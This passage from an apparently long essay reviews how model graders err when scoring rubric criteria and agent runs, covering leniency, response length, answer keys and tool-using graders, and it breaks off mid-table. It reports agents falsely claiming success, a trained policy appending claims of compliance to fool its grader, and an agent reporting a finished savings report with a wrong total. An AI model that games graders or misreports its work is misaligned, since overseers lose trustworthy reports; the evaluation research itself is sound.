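The reviewers' agreement and kappa imply that they marked about 81% of the criteria as met, which leaves about 38 unmet. The grader disagreed with the first reviewer 21 times. If just over half of these disagreements were false positives, it accepted roughly 29% of the unmet criteria, and if all of them were, it accepted roughly 55%. The grader erred more often by accepting even though Santos and colleagues had revised its prompt over several rounds to reduce its disagreements with people.

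When most criteria are met, false positives shrink the measured difference between two models more than the same number of false negatives would. Suppose 160 criteria are met and 40 are unmet. A grader whose only errors are 20 false positives has a specificity of 0.5, so the measured difference is half the true difference. A grader whose only errors are 20 false negatives has a sensitivity of 0.875, so the measured difference is seven-eighths of the true difference. This suggests that, when most criteria are met, the view that leniency is the better direction of error for a benchmark that ranks models is wrong.

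Leniency looks different when a rubric mostly lists faults. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native-speaker experts wrote 103 prompts about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and graded 302 responses from three models. Five model graders then applied the same rubrics, though none graded responses from its own company's models. The table shows how far their scores were from the experts' scores, in percentage points of the available positive credit.

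| Grader | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

Four of the five graders scored responses too generously on average. Grok 4.3 has the largest absolute error but only a small signed error, because it errs a lot in both directions. This doesn't fit Abdoli and colleagues' argument that leniency and distance from the expert are the same failure on such a rubric.

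The positive criteria are the same for every response to a prompt, and the expert adds negative criteria for the errors in each response. One prompt asks what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. A response by Muse Spark, a model from Meta, missed both names and gave several wrong ones. It failed all five positive criteria and triggered six negative ones, for a score of −26 out of 37, or −70%. If a grader overlooked just one of the wrong names, with a weight of −4, the score would rise by 11 percentage points. On a rubric of this size, even Qwen Plus's average error of 6.56 points is equivalent to less than one missed fault per response.

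A grader misses a fault when it answers "0" instead of "Error Present". This is a false negative, although it raises the score. A grader biased toward "yes" would answer "Error Present" every time, and on this benchmark it would always be right, because the experts wrote negative criteria only for faults they had found. Leniency on these criteria therefore can't come from a preference for "yes".

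This way of writing negative criteria also makes graders look lenient. Every listed fault is present, so the only possible error on a negative criterion is to miss the fault, which raises the score. Even a grader whose errors were random and unbiased would look lenient on these criteria. GPT-5.4's slight strictness must therefore come from rejecting positive criteria that the experts accepted. Adding some faults that the response doesn't contain would make the test fairer.

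Abdoli and colleagues don't report errors separately for positive and negative criteria, so the size of this effect is unknown. They had only one expert grade each response and found that the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. The signed errors therefore measure graders against a human standard that varies within the dataset.

### Three tendencies that look like leniency

The Arabic benchmark shows why "lenient" is too broad a description. At least three tendencies can make a grader accept too much:

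- **Acquiescence** is a preference for agreeing with a statement, whatever it says. The term comes from research on surveys, where some people tend to agree with any statement.
- **Favouring the response** means leaning towards whichever verdict gives the higher score.
- **Accepting partial fulfilment** means treating a statement as true when the response satisfies only part of it.

All three tendencies produce false positives on positive criteria, so an ordinary rubric can't distinguish them, but negative criteria and deliberately incomplete responses can. The table shows how a grader with a strong form of each tendency would judge two criteria from the peanut example, "tells the user to call emergency services immediately" and "tells the user to give an antihistamine tablet".

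| What the response does | Right verdict | Acquiescence | Favouring the response | Accepting partial fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions emergency services | Unmet | Met (wrong) | Met (wrong) | Unmet |
| Says to call them if the friend gets worse | Unmet | Met (wrong) | Met (wrong) | Met (wrong) |
| Recommends the tablet | Met | Met | Unmet (wrong) | Met |
| Never mentions the tablet | Unmet | Met (wrong) | Unmet | Unmet |

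Researchers could run an experiment with many criteria, write responses of all four kinds for each pair, and have experts confirm the labels. They would also need responses that plainly give the required advice, because a careless grader and one that favours the response both miss faults, but the careless one will also miss some of the good advice. In half of the prompts, they could ask the grader whether the response violates the criterion instead of whether it meets it. If the grader then found too many violations, it would be biased towards the word "yes" rather than towards a good score.

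Each tendency needs a different remedy. Mixing positively and negatively worded criteria would partly cancel out acquiescence in the total score, but it would not correct a grader that favours the response. Splitting a criterion into its separate conditions addresses partial fulfilment but may not change the other two tendencies.

Zhu's grader accepted about a tenth of the statements that were absent from an answer. Partial fulfilment alone can't easily explain this, although many of those answers contained a distractor on the same sub-topic, which the grader may have counted as a partial match. Most of the false positives that Peng and colleagues describe in RuVerBench are clear cases of partial fulfilment.

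### Unfinished tasks that look finished

Partial fulfilment also seems to be the main problem when graders judge agents that operate a computer. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, of which 57% failed. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each verdict covers a whole task, so it is closer to a judgement on several criteria than on one. In the standard set-up, the grader sees the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

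Sun and colleagues tested 27 graders on the full set and on a hard subset of 284 runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed about. The table shows the results for six of the graders.

| Grader | Full set: successes accepted | Full set: failures rejected | Hard set: successes accepted | Hard set: failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
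| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 87.9% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |

Across all graders, false positives outnumbered false negatives three to one, and for the strongest graders about two to one. The runs included more failures than successes, but this explains only a little of the imbalance. A grader equally accurate on both would produce 1.3 false positives for every false negative.

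In two-thirds of all errors, the grader accepted an incomplete task, and this type made up at least 48% of every grader's errors. A language model sorted the errors into types, and people rechecked its work. The strict standard for success may partly explain these errors. An agent fails if it gives the right answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer, and a grader could easily overlook this rule even though it is in the prompt.

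Sun and colleagues argue that graders rely too much on the agent's own account, so a false claim of success at the end of a run can mislead them. When the researchers removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing a different selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same grader with some randomness (6% to 9%).

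These results show that the text matters a great deal, but not that false claims cause the errors. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text contains useful information, such as what the agent typed. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. A more direct test would change only the run's last message, for example from "I have finished" to "I could not finish". If the grader's verdict changed, the claim would be the cause.

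### Evidence of graders that are too strict

Graders in these studies are often too lenient, but a minority in *OSReward* reject too many successful runs. The strictest accepted only 73.0% of successful runs on the full set and rejected 92.2% of failed ones. On the hard set, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each rejected more than half of the successful runs.

As on RuVerBench, a model's strictness changes with the task. GPT-5.4 was slightly strict on the Arabic rubrics but almost evenly balanced in *OSReward*, where it accepted 87.3% of successes and rejected 87.0% of failures. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict on RuVerBench's research reports but lenient on the Arabic rubrics.

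Outside hints can also make graders stricter. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), four graders judged whether agents had completed tasks such as migrating a database or fixing software. The graders could run code, query databases and inspect files, and automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts. Each grader judged a run three times without a hint, then three more times with a note that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note contained no evidence.

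The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the grader and dataset. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned a larger share than false notes of success, so it was easier to make graders reject good work than accept bad work. In 67% of one Claude grader's harmful changes and 75% of the other's, the grader investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note.

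This is compatible with the evidence of leniency, because it concerns how easily a hint changes a verdict, not which way the grader leans without one. The asymmetry may come from the task itself. One unmet requirement is enough to fail a run, and that specific defect is still evidence of failure when a note says the run succeeded. A pass requires everything to be right, so some doubt always remains. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, is the exception, and it fits this explanation because its runs often include passing tests, which are specific evidence of success. Brown and colleagues also suggest that passing tests make a correct verdict harder to overturn, though they mention possible data leakage as another factor.

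### What it costs to make a grader stricter

Most remedies for leniency also make graders reject some good responses. Sun and colleagues trained two open Qwen3.5 models to be less lenient. They first fine-tuned each model on almost 100,000 example judgments, keeping only runs on which strong graders agreed, and then used reinforcement learning on failed runs that looked successful. The counts below are calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates on the full set of 440 successes and 579 failures.

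| Grader | False positives before | False positives after | False negatives before | False negatives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model | 232 | 81 | 5 | 59 |
| 35-billion-parameter model | 148 | 80 | 33 | 66 |

After training, the smaller model rejected 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9%, but accepted 86.6% of successes, down from 98.9%. Training removed about 2.8 false positives for every false negative it added, compared with about two for the larger model. Both models became more accurate, but the smaller one improved more because it had been so lenient before training.

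Longer or stricter prompts are easier to try, but their effects are less predictable. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, the long prompt added almost two false negatives for each false positive it removed. GPT-5.6 Terra made 22 false positives with either the minimal or the long prompt, but the long prompt raised its false negatives from 9 to 56. Peng and colleagues' strict instructions had similarly mixed effects, so it makes sense to measure both error rates before tightening a prompt.

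Brown and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test four remedies for misleading notes. The note always contradicted the grader's original verdict, so it was false only when that verdict was right. The table shows how often the grader changed its verdict when the note was false and when it was true.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
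| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checking skill distilled from the grader's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Citing evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of each "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning preserved the most correct verdicts but also prevented many useful corrections. Whether it helps overall depends on how accurate the grader is without a note. If the grader is right 80% of the time, then in every 100 verdicts the warning preserves about 10 correct ones and prevents about 4 corrections. Below 58% accuracy, the warning does more harm than good. These changes go in both directions, so they don't show how many false negatives the warning causes. The warning was written for this kind of note, and Brown and colleagues expect a more general warning to work less well.

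The number of false negatives worth accepting depends on how the grader is used. For a benchmark, a developer can correct the average score for known error rates instead of making the grader stricter. That correction doesn't help in training, where each false positive can reinforce a bad response and each false negative can discourage a good one.

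## How response length changes verdicts

A grader's error rates can also vary with the length of the response. Longer responses usually score higher on rubrics, and some of that is deserved because they contain more. Suppose a short answer to the peanut message only tells the user to call emergency services. A longer answer that also tells the user to use an injector deserves a higher score. But if the added text only describes what injectors are and how many people carry them, the grader may mistake this for advice to use one. The grader may also overlook the right instruction when it appears in the middle of a long answer.

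The false match and the overlooked passage are grader errors, while the extra advice is a real improvement. A rising score therefore doesn't show whether the grader has become less accurate.

The next table gives a hypothetical example with 100 positive criteria of equal weight.

| Response | Criteria truly met | True positives | False positives | False positive rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
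| Concise | 40 | 40 | 6 of 60 | 10% | 46 |
| Detailed, with useful additions | 60 | 60 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 64 |
| Detailed, with padding only | 40 | 40 | 24 of 60 | 40% | 64 |
| Detailed, with useful additions that the grader partly overlooks | 60 | 48 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 52 |

Useful additions and padding both raise the score from 46 to 64. Padding makes the grader accept four times as many unmet criteria, while useful additions leave its accuracy unchanged. In the last row, the response improves by 20 points, but its score rises by only 6.

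### A clinical experiment with three lengths

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed response length in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their Chinese-language benchmark has two kinds of open-ended task. Standardized scenarios state the clinical question, while real-world scenarios present a laboratory report and leave the model to find the problem. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, gives a verdict on each physician-written criterion. A response's score is the share of available points it earns, or zero if it makes any of the listed safety errors.

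Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 284 standardized and 122 real-world scenarios under three instructions. The first asked for a concise but complete interpretation, the second for an interpretation with no length specified, and the third for a detailed interpretation. From concise to detailed, median length rose from about 505 to 1,904 characters for DeepSeek and from 823 to 2,518 for Qwen, and scores rose as well. The table shows the increase in score per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

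| Model | Standardized scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

Zhao and colleagues average the four slopes to get 0.0575 per 1,000 characters and use this to adjust the scores of all ten models in their benchmark:

adjusted score = max(0, score − 0.0000575 × (length − reference length))

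The reference length is the median length of all ten models' ordinary answers, which is 1,151 characters for standardized scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. A score of 0.40 on a real-world answer would drop to about 0.34 if the answer had 2,730 characters and rise to about 0.46 if it had 730. Answers with a safety error stay at zero.

The adjustment left the ranking on real-world scenarios unchanged. On standardized scenarios, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.93. Kimi K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456 and took second place from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which fell from 0.453 to 0.407.

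Zhao and colleagues call this a sensitivity analysis because they estimated the slope on two models and applied it to ten. It tests whether the ranking would hold under a plausible deduction for length, but it doesn't remove the influence of length. Even the two models they measured differ on standardized scenarios, where DeepSeek's slope is almost twice Qwen's. The instructions also changed what the models wrote, not just how much, so the slope includes points that detailed answers earned for their additional content, and deducting those points underrates a thorough model.

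### How much of the increase could be grader error?

We can't answer this directly from the experiment, because Zhao and colleagues don't report the grader's accuracy at each length. They did check the grader on DeepSeek's answers to 159 real-world scenarios, where it agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 verdicts.

DeepSeek's detailed answers were about 1,400 characters longer than its concise ones, which at its real-world slope corresponds to a score increase of about 0.07. The ten models did not earn 55% to 82% of the points on these scenarios, so for false positives alone to add 0.07, the grader's false positive rate would have to rise by 9 to 13 percentage points between concise and detailed answers. In the physician check, the rate was at most about 8%, even counting every disagreement as a false positive. The grader would therefore have to be clearly worse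 on detailed answers than on those the physicians checked, and almost free of false positives on concise ones. That is possible but unlikely, so at least part of the score increase is probably deserved.

A result from Mahmoud and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They followed 500 medical prompts through eight stages of a training run in which responses grew longer. Within the same prompt, length correlated with success on criteria that require some content, such as a fact or a disclaimer (0.53), but not with success on criteria that penalise errors or forbid something. This suggests that graders weren't just favouring long responses, which should have raised success on both groups. But the longer responses also contained more incorrect claims, which could have hidden such a bias in the second group, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The result also doesn't show whether longer responses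 met more of the content criteria or graders wrongly marked more of them as met.

Other observational results have the same limitation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question scored by the same grader, and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher. By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no length bias when graders had an answer key.

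### Tests that would isolate the errors

In one suitable design, experts would label every criterion separately for the concise, default and detailed answers. Researchers could then calculate the false positive and false negative rates at each length. Zhao and colleagues' physicians would need to judge about 2,600 more criteria, covering two new answers to each of the 159 scenarios. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 10% requires about 430 unmet criteria at each length, and their sample of ordinary answers seems to contain about 900.

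A detailed answer meets many of the easy criteria, so the ones it still fails may be harder to judge than those a short answer fails. Comparing verdicts only on criteria that an answer fails at all three lengths would avoid this problem. Physicians can also overlook a sentence in a long answer, which would make their labels less reliable as length increases.

Padding avoids both problems. Researchers take responses that already have gold labels and add text irrelevant to the criteria, so the correct verdicts stay the same. If verdicts then change more often than they do between repeated runs, the added text is the cause. A paragraph about an unrelated subject can only distract the grader from the evidence, but the grader could also mistake a paragraph on how epinephrine works for meeting the criterion "tells the user to use an injector". An expert still has to confirm the labels, because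 putting three paragraphs of background before the advice to call emergency services could make it debatable whether the response still says to call "immediately".

No published experiment of either kind appears to report error rates on single criteria. Zhu's constructed answers vary in length and have known labels, so they could provide a first estimate of how length affects errors, but the published error rates don't separate short answers from long ones. On RuVerBench, the best grader scored lower on coding trajectories than on the much shorter research reports, but the tasks and criteria also differed.

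The closest experiment on padding measured changes in total scores. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) used 545 short answers by students to questions about workplace and study situations, such as how two friends could have planned a group project better. They added four kinds of text to each answer and measured the change in score in standard deviations. In their scoring system, a language model checks the answer for relevant features, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and a regression model converts these into a score from 1 to 5.

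| Added text | Average words | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 | +0.16 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer and had almost no effect on the average score, which is reassuring because the added text was on topic. The stock sentence raised scores slightly, but besides adding length, it states an attitude that some of the questions may reward. Repeating the answer lowered scores, whereas an earlier study of a scoring system that didn't use a large language model found that repetition raised them by 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

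These results don't rule out length errors in verdicts, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average. Even with padding, the answers were around 100 words long, far shorter than a typical chatbot response, and problems may appear only in much longer texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a response of about 12,000 tokens that discussed related software at length but gave the user's actual problem only a few sentences. The grader wrongly treated all this material as a real answer. This is only one case, though, and the grader was judging the response as a whole rather than a single criterion.

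### Verbosity bias in comparisons

The better-known evidence of "verbosity bias" comes from graders that choose between two responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, measured graders' preference for longer responses at 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. People therefore share much of this preference, and only the difference suggests a bias in the graders.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, shows that length bias varies by grader. GPT-4o mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5 7B favoured them 1.9 points less. When people called a pair a tie but the grader chose a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. This is stronger evidence of bias than the overall preference for longer responses, because people had judged the two responses equal in quality.

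The cleanest of these tests adds the same harmless padding to responses. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for several MiniMax models, so the stronger graders were less biased but still affected by padding.

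Length bias in pairwise comparisons may not carry over to verdicts on a single criterion. A judge choosing between two answers has to weigh completeness against brevity, and can use length as a shortcut for assessing quality. That shortcut is less useful for a specific criterion such as "tells the user to call emergency services". But a longer response contains more passages that a judge could mistake for meeting the criterion, and a test of overall preference might never reveal that error. The pairwise results are a reason to test single-criterion verdicts for length effects, but they can't be used to determine how often those verdicts are wrong.

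### Penalties, length limits and quotations

A length penalty, such as Zhao and colleagues' adjustment, subtracts points for each character, which changes the total but not the verdicts. In the hypothetical example, the padded response and the one with useful additions would lose the same number of points if they were equally long, although only the padded one had received undeserved points.

The size of the length penalty can decide which model ranks higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives length-adjusted scores for a medical model on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark for clinicians. The penalty per 1,000 characters is 7.84 points on the first and 2.94 on the second. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700, so KMed-31B lost almost 19 points more to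 the penalty. After adjustment it trails by 16 points (25.3 against 41.2), which implies it led by about 3 before. With the smaller penalty from HealthBench Professional, it would trail by about 4. Readers need both the raw and adjusted scores to see how much of a gap comes from the length penalty.

Developers can also limit length when they generate the response. *MDIA* (2026), a system of several medical agents tested on HealthBench Professional, added a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and told the model to cut filler but keep items such as doses and warning signs. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At the benchmark's rate, that alone would reduce the length penalty by about 4.7 points, so a higher adjusted score after such a change isn't evidence of more accurate verdicts. In MDIA's data, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for 2,000 to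 3,000 characters and 0.71 for 4,000 to 5,000. The questions may have differed between these groups, but the low scores fit MDIA's explanation that short answers leave out content the rubric requires.

Graders may be bad at applying a criterion against excessive length. Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of each response in Rao and Callison-Burch's set of 100 chatbot conversations. It recognised 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. A program can count characters more reliably, but it can't determine whether the length is justified.

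None of these measures corrects a wrong verdict, but requiring the grader to quote the passage that fulfils the criterion might. A program can check that the quotation appears in the response, and a reader can quickly see whether it says what the criterion requires. This should help most when the grader credits something the response never states. It helps less when the quoted passage almost meets the criterion, or when the criterion forbids something and there is no passage to quote. Hong and colleagues already require supporting evidence in RULERS, but they don't measure whether this reduces errors on longer texts.

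*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shortened the source document that a grader used to check answers for errors. The grader found 92.7% of the errors with the whole document and 90.8% with only the relevant sentences, so removing the surrounding text lost little but didn't help. Asking the grader to restate the facts before judging made it worse. To test whether selecting passages helps with long responses, researchers would have to give the grader either the full response or only the selected passages and compare both error rates. Any relevant passage that the selection step missed would count as a false negative on a positive criterion.

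## Whether a point is mentioned or correctly made

A quotation can prove that a response discusses a dose, but not that the dose is right. Suppose a user asks for the usual starting dose of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. For most adults it is 5 mg a day, but the response says 50 mg. A rubric could test this point with three wordings.

| Criterion | Right verdict | What the grader needs to know |
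|---|---|---|
| The response mentions the starting dose. | Met | That "50 mg" is a dose |
| The response states the correct starting dose. | Unmet | The correct dose, from memory or a look-up |
| The response states the starting dose as 5 mg a day. | Unmet | Nothing beyond the criterion |

The first verdict is open to argument, because some experts would take "the starting dose" to mean the right one. But even a tenfold overdose meets the criterion as literally worded, so a grader that marks it as met has made no mistake. With the second wording, "met" is a false positive, because the grader either lacks the correct dose or didn't check. With the third, the grader only has to compare two numbers. Abdoli and colleagues wanted each criterion in their Arabic rubrics to contain every fact needed for a verdict. Where criteria relied on implicit cultural knowledge, their graders and experts disagreed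 systematically.

### Exam grading with and without the official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Jhen-Ke Lin, August 2026) tested how much graders depend on a supplied answer. Lin chose 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams: ten short answers, ten essays and four drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol read the exam papers and extracted a scoring standard for each question. Each standard included the official answer, criteria with several score levels, or both, depending on what the exam board had published.

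GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered all the questions. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. No human marked the exams, so the configurations also graded a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers as a check. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

The choice of grader hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance, differences between graders explained 0.2%, and graders' disagreements about particular answers explained 4.3%. More reasoning effort raised the score of Luna's own answers from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but changed the average score it gave as a grader by only 0.001. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave much the same scores as the cheaper ones.

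The 0.2% measures only how much graders differ in overall generosity, so it is not an error rate. A grader that was too generous on half of the answers and too strict by the same amount on the other half would add nothing to it, and a mistake that all graders made would count towards the 95.6%.

Lin then removed parts of the scoring standard for twelve of the questions and had the same graders mark the same answers again. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when it makes no difference who grades.

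| What the grader received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full scoring standard | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer without the criteria | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Without the official answer, graders became more generous and agreed less. They still separated good from bad answers to a maths question and a civics question, which they could work out without it. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third. Reasoning effort also began to matter, as it would if graders had to solve the question before marking it. A criterion such as "States the correct starting dose" also leaves the grader without the official answer, because it doesn't give the dose.

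The result for criteria is weaker than it looks, because only five of the twelve questions separated the writers well enough to show an effect on the spread of scores, and three of the twelve were essays with no official answer to keep. An official exam answer also tends to contain the points that the criteria would list. Most open-ended tasks have no official answer, so the criteria have to supply the reference values, such as "5 mg a day".

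Lin also looked for two biases known from graders that compare pairs of responses. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the grader. But Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's (about 520 characters against 230), and the two models' average scores differed by only 0.007. Lin concludes that longer answers to the same question score higher because they cover more of the required points. The similar averages make a large bonus for length unlikely, though a difference in quality between the two models could hide a small one. The answers were also short, with even Sonnet's averaging only about a paragraph.

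Graders also showed no sign of favouring their own model family. Luna graders gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet graders gave Luna's 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Sonnet graders favoured Sonnet's answers less than Luna graders did, the opposite of what self-preference would produce. The test used only one model per family, so it can't rule out this bias in other models.

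### From exam questions to open-ended work

Lin's study is least informative about essays, the part of it closest to ordinary open-ended work. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether graders had a standard with 26 score levels or no standard at all. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart, and only human markers could determine which.

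The other questions are easier to grade than most rubric criteria. Exam boards write questions so that different markers can give the same score, and the answers in this study were short and mostly good. Clear but wrong answers, such as 50 mg, were probably uncommon. The cheaper graders were also capable models, so the study can't show how weak a grader can be before an answer key stops helping.

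The banking tasks of Dücker and colleagues show that grader choice can matter even when criteria contain the answer. Many of their criteria state an expected figure, such as a value "within ±5% of $102.1bn", but the grader still has to find the agent's version in a set of spreadsheets and slides. They ran their grader, Gandalf, with eight models, and its F1 on unmet criteria ranged from 0.719 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.895 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the other models were much closer together, and GPT-5.4 mini (0.883) nearly matched GPT-5.4 (0.892), which is more in line with Lin's result.

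### Wrong content on the right topic

A direct test would change only the value in a response, such as from 5 mg to 50 mg, and count how many verdicts change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did something similar, but kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. It used 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses by Gemma and Llama models, and Mistral 7B rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. The grader reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of the Gemma pairs and 32.2% of the Llama pairs.

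These figures probably overstate the problem. If a criterion changes from "tells the user to stop taking the drug" to "tells the user to keep taking the drug", a response that says neither fails both versions, so the grader is right to keep its verdict at "unmet". The share of pairs marked "met" under both wordings would be a better measure, because marking both "met" is always an error. Zhu's answers with planted distractors don't have this flaw, and the grader accepted about a tenth of the statements absent from them.

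Studies of related tasks also suggest that keywords can mislead models. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), the most common error of models judging search results was wrongly marking passages as relevant, and these passages often contained the words of the query but no useful information. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), a model selecting papers for a literature review on open-source software included a diabetes case study because it mentioned open-source software for insulin delivery. Both tasks involve judging relevance, for which a shared keyword is a more reasonable clue than it is for a criterion that requires a particular fact.

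A grader can correctly reject an answer when a few changed words alter its meaning. Deng and colleagues changed a correct student answer from "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off". Their grader had the reference answer "The motor will run" and rejected the changed version. They list this as a failure to recognise a synonym, but note that the change altered the meaning, so the rejection was right.

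A grader can also give the wrong verdict on a question it can answer correctly. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) compared graders' verdicts with an answer key, including on PopQA, a set of trivia questions. Graders rejected correct answers more often when they couldn't answer the question themselves, but two-thirds to four-fifths of the correct answers they rejected were to questions they could answer. Telling one grader to accept only answers it was certain of raised the share of correct answers it rejected only slightly, from 8.9% to 10.4% for one model's answers and from 11.2% to 12.6% for another's. It still accepted most answers overall.

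Even a criterion with a reference value may not settle how to grade a response that says 50 mg in its first paragraph and 5 mg in its last. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) told its grader to accept a long answer if it "eventually provides correct information", which would probably credit this response. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) instead asked which answer the response finally commits to. That rule deals better with a response that guesses several doses, but it requires more interpretation. Of the answers a human had read as correct in a check of 200 conversations, the grader marked 14 as incorrect and 7 as unclear. Neither rule is strict enough for a drug dose, since a patient may act on the first number. A separate negative criterion for any dangerous dose would be safer.

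### Graders that look for evidence first

A grader can use tools to check a claim instead of relying on memory. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small grader, ReVeR, that can write and run Python programs. It is meant to use these programs for criteria that code can decide from the text alone, such as word counts, forbidden terms, valid formatting and arithmetic. It judges the rest, such as relevance and the quality of reasoning, by reading.

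In one example, the letter "p" had to appear at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and preferred the right response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, which grades only by reading, preferred the wrong one every time. A program is less useful for the dose criterion, because it can confirm that "5 mg" appears but not that the response recommends it as the starting dose.

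Liu and Wang also used several graders to train Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, then tested it on instructions whose fulfilment a program can check.

| Grader used in training | Prompts with every instruction met (IFEval, strict) | Accuracy on MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Rubric-RM, reading only | 75.0% | 51.3% |
| Rubric-ARM, reading only | 63.4% | 39.3% |
| ReVeR, first version | 76.0% | 58.7% |
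| ReVeR, further-trained rubric writer | 76.0% | 55.6% |

ReVeR did best on both tests, but its lead over Rubric-RM on IFEval is only one point. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM ended 56 of its 541 IFEval responses with a claim that it had followed the instructions, compared with one before training. Liu and Wang point out that a claim of compliance can't change a word count. But the policy trained with Rubric-RM made only one such claim, even though Rubric-RM, like Rubric-ARM, has no tools. ReVeR also writes its rubrics differently and scores responses one at a time instead of in pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from running programs.

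When the response is an agent's report on its own work, the evidence needed to check it is often outside the text. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies that the report is done. The report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved gives $1,832.48, a discrepancy that a grader cannot detect from the reply alone.

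Their grader, Sauron, searches both the final files and the record of the agent's actions. It proposes claims, such as "the saved total is $1,147", and records where it found each one. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and Sauron can give a verdict only if the verified claims support it. Sanayei and colleagues tested it on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. They also planted faults in 637 further runs, including invented claims and updates that silently failed, and paired each run with a clean version. All the graders in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol.

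| Grader | F1 on unmet criteria | Planted faults found | False alarms on clean runs |
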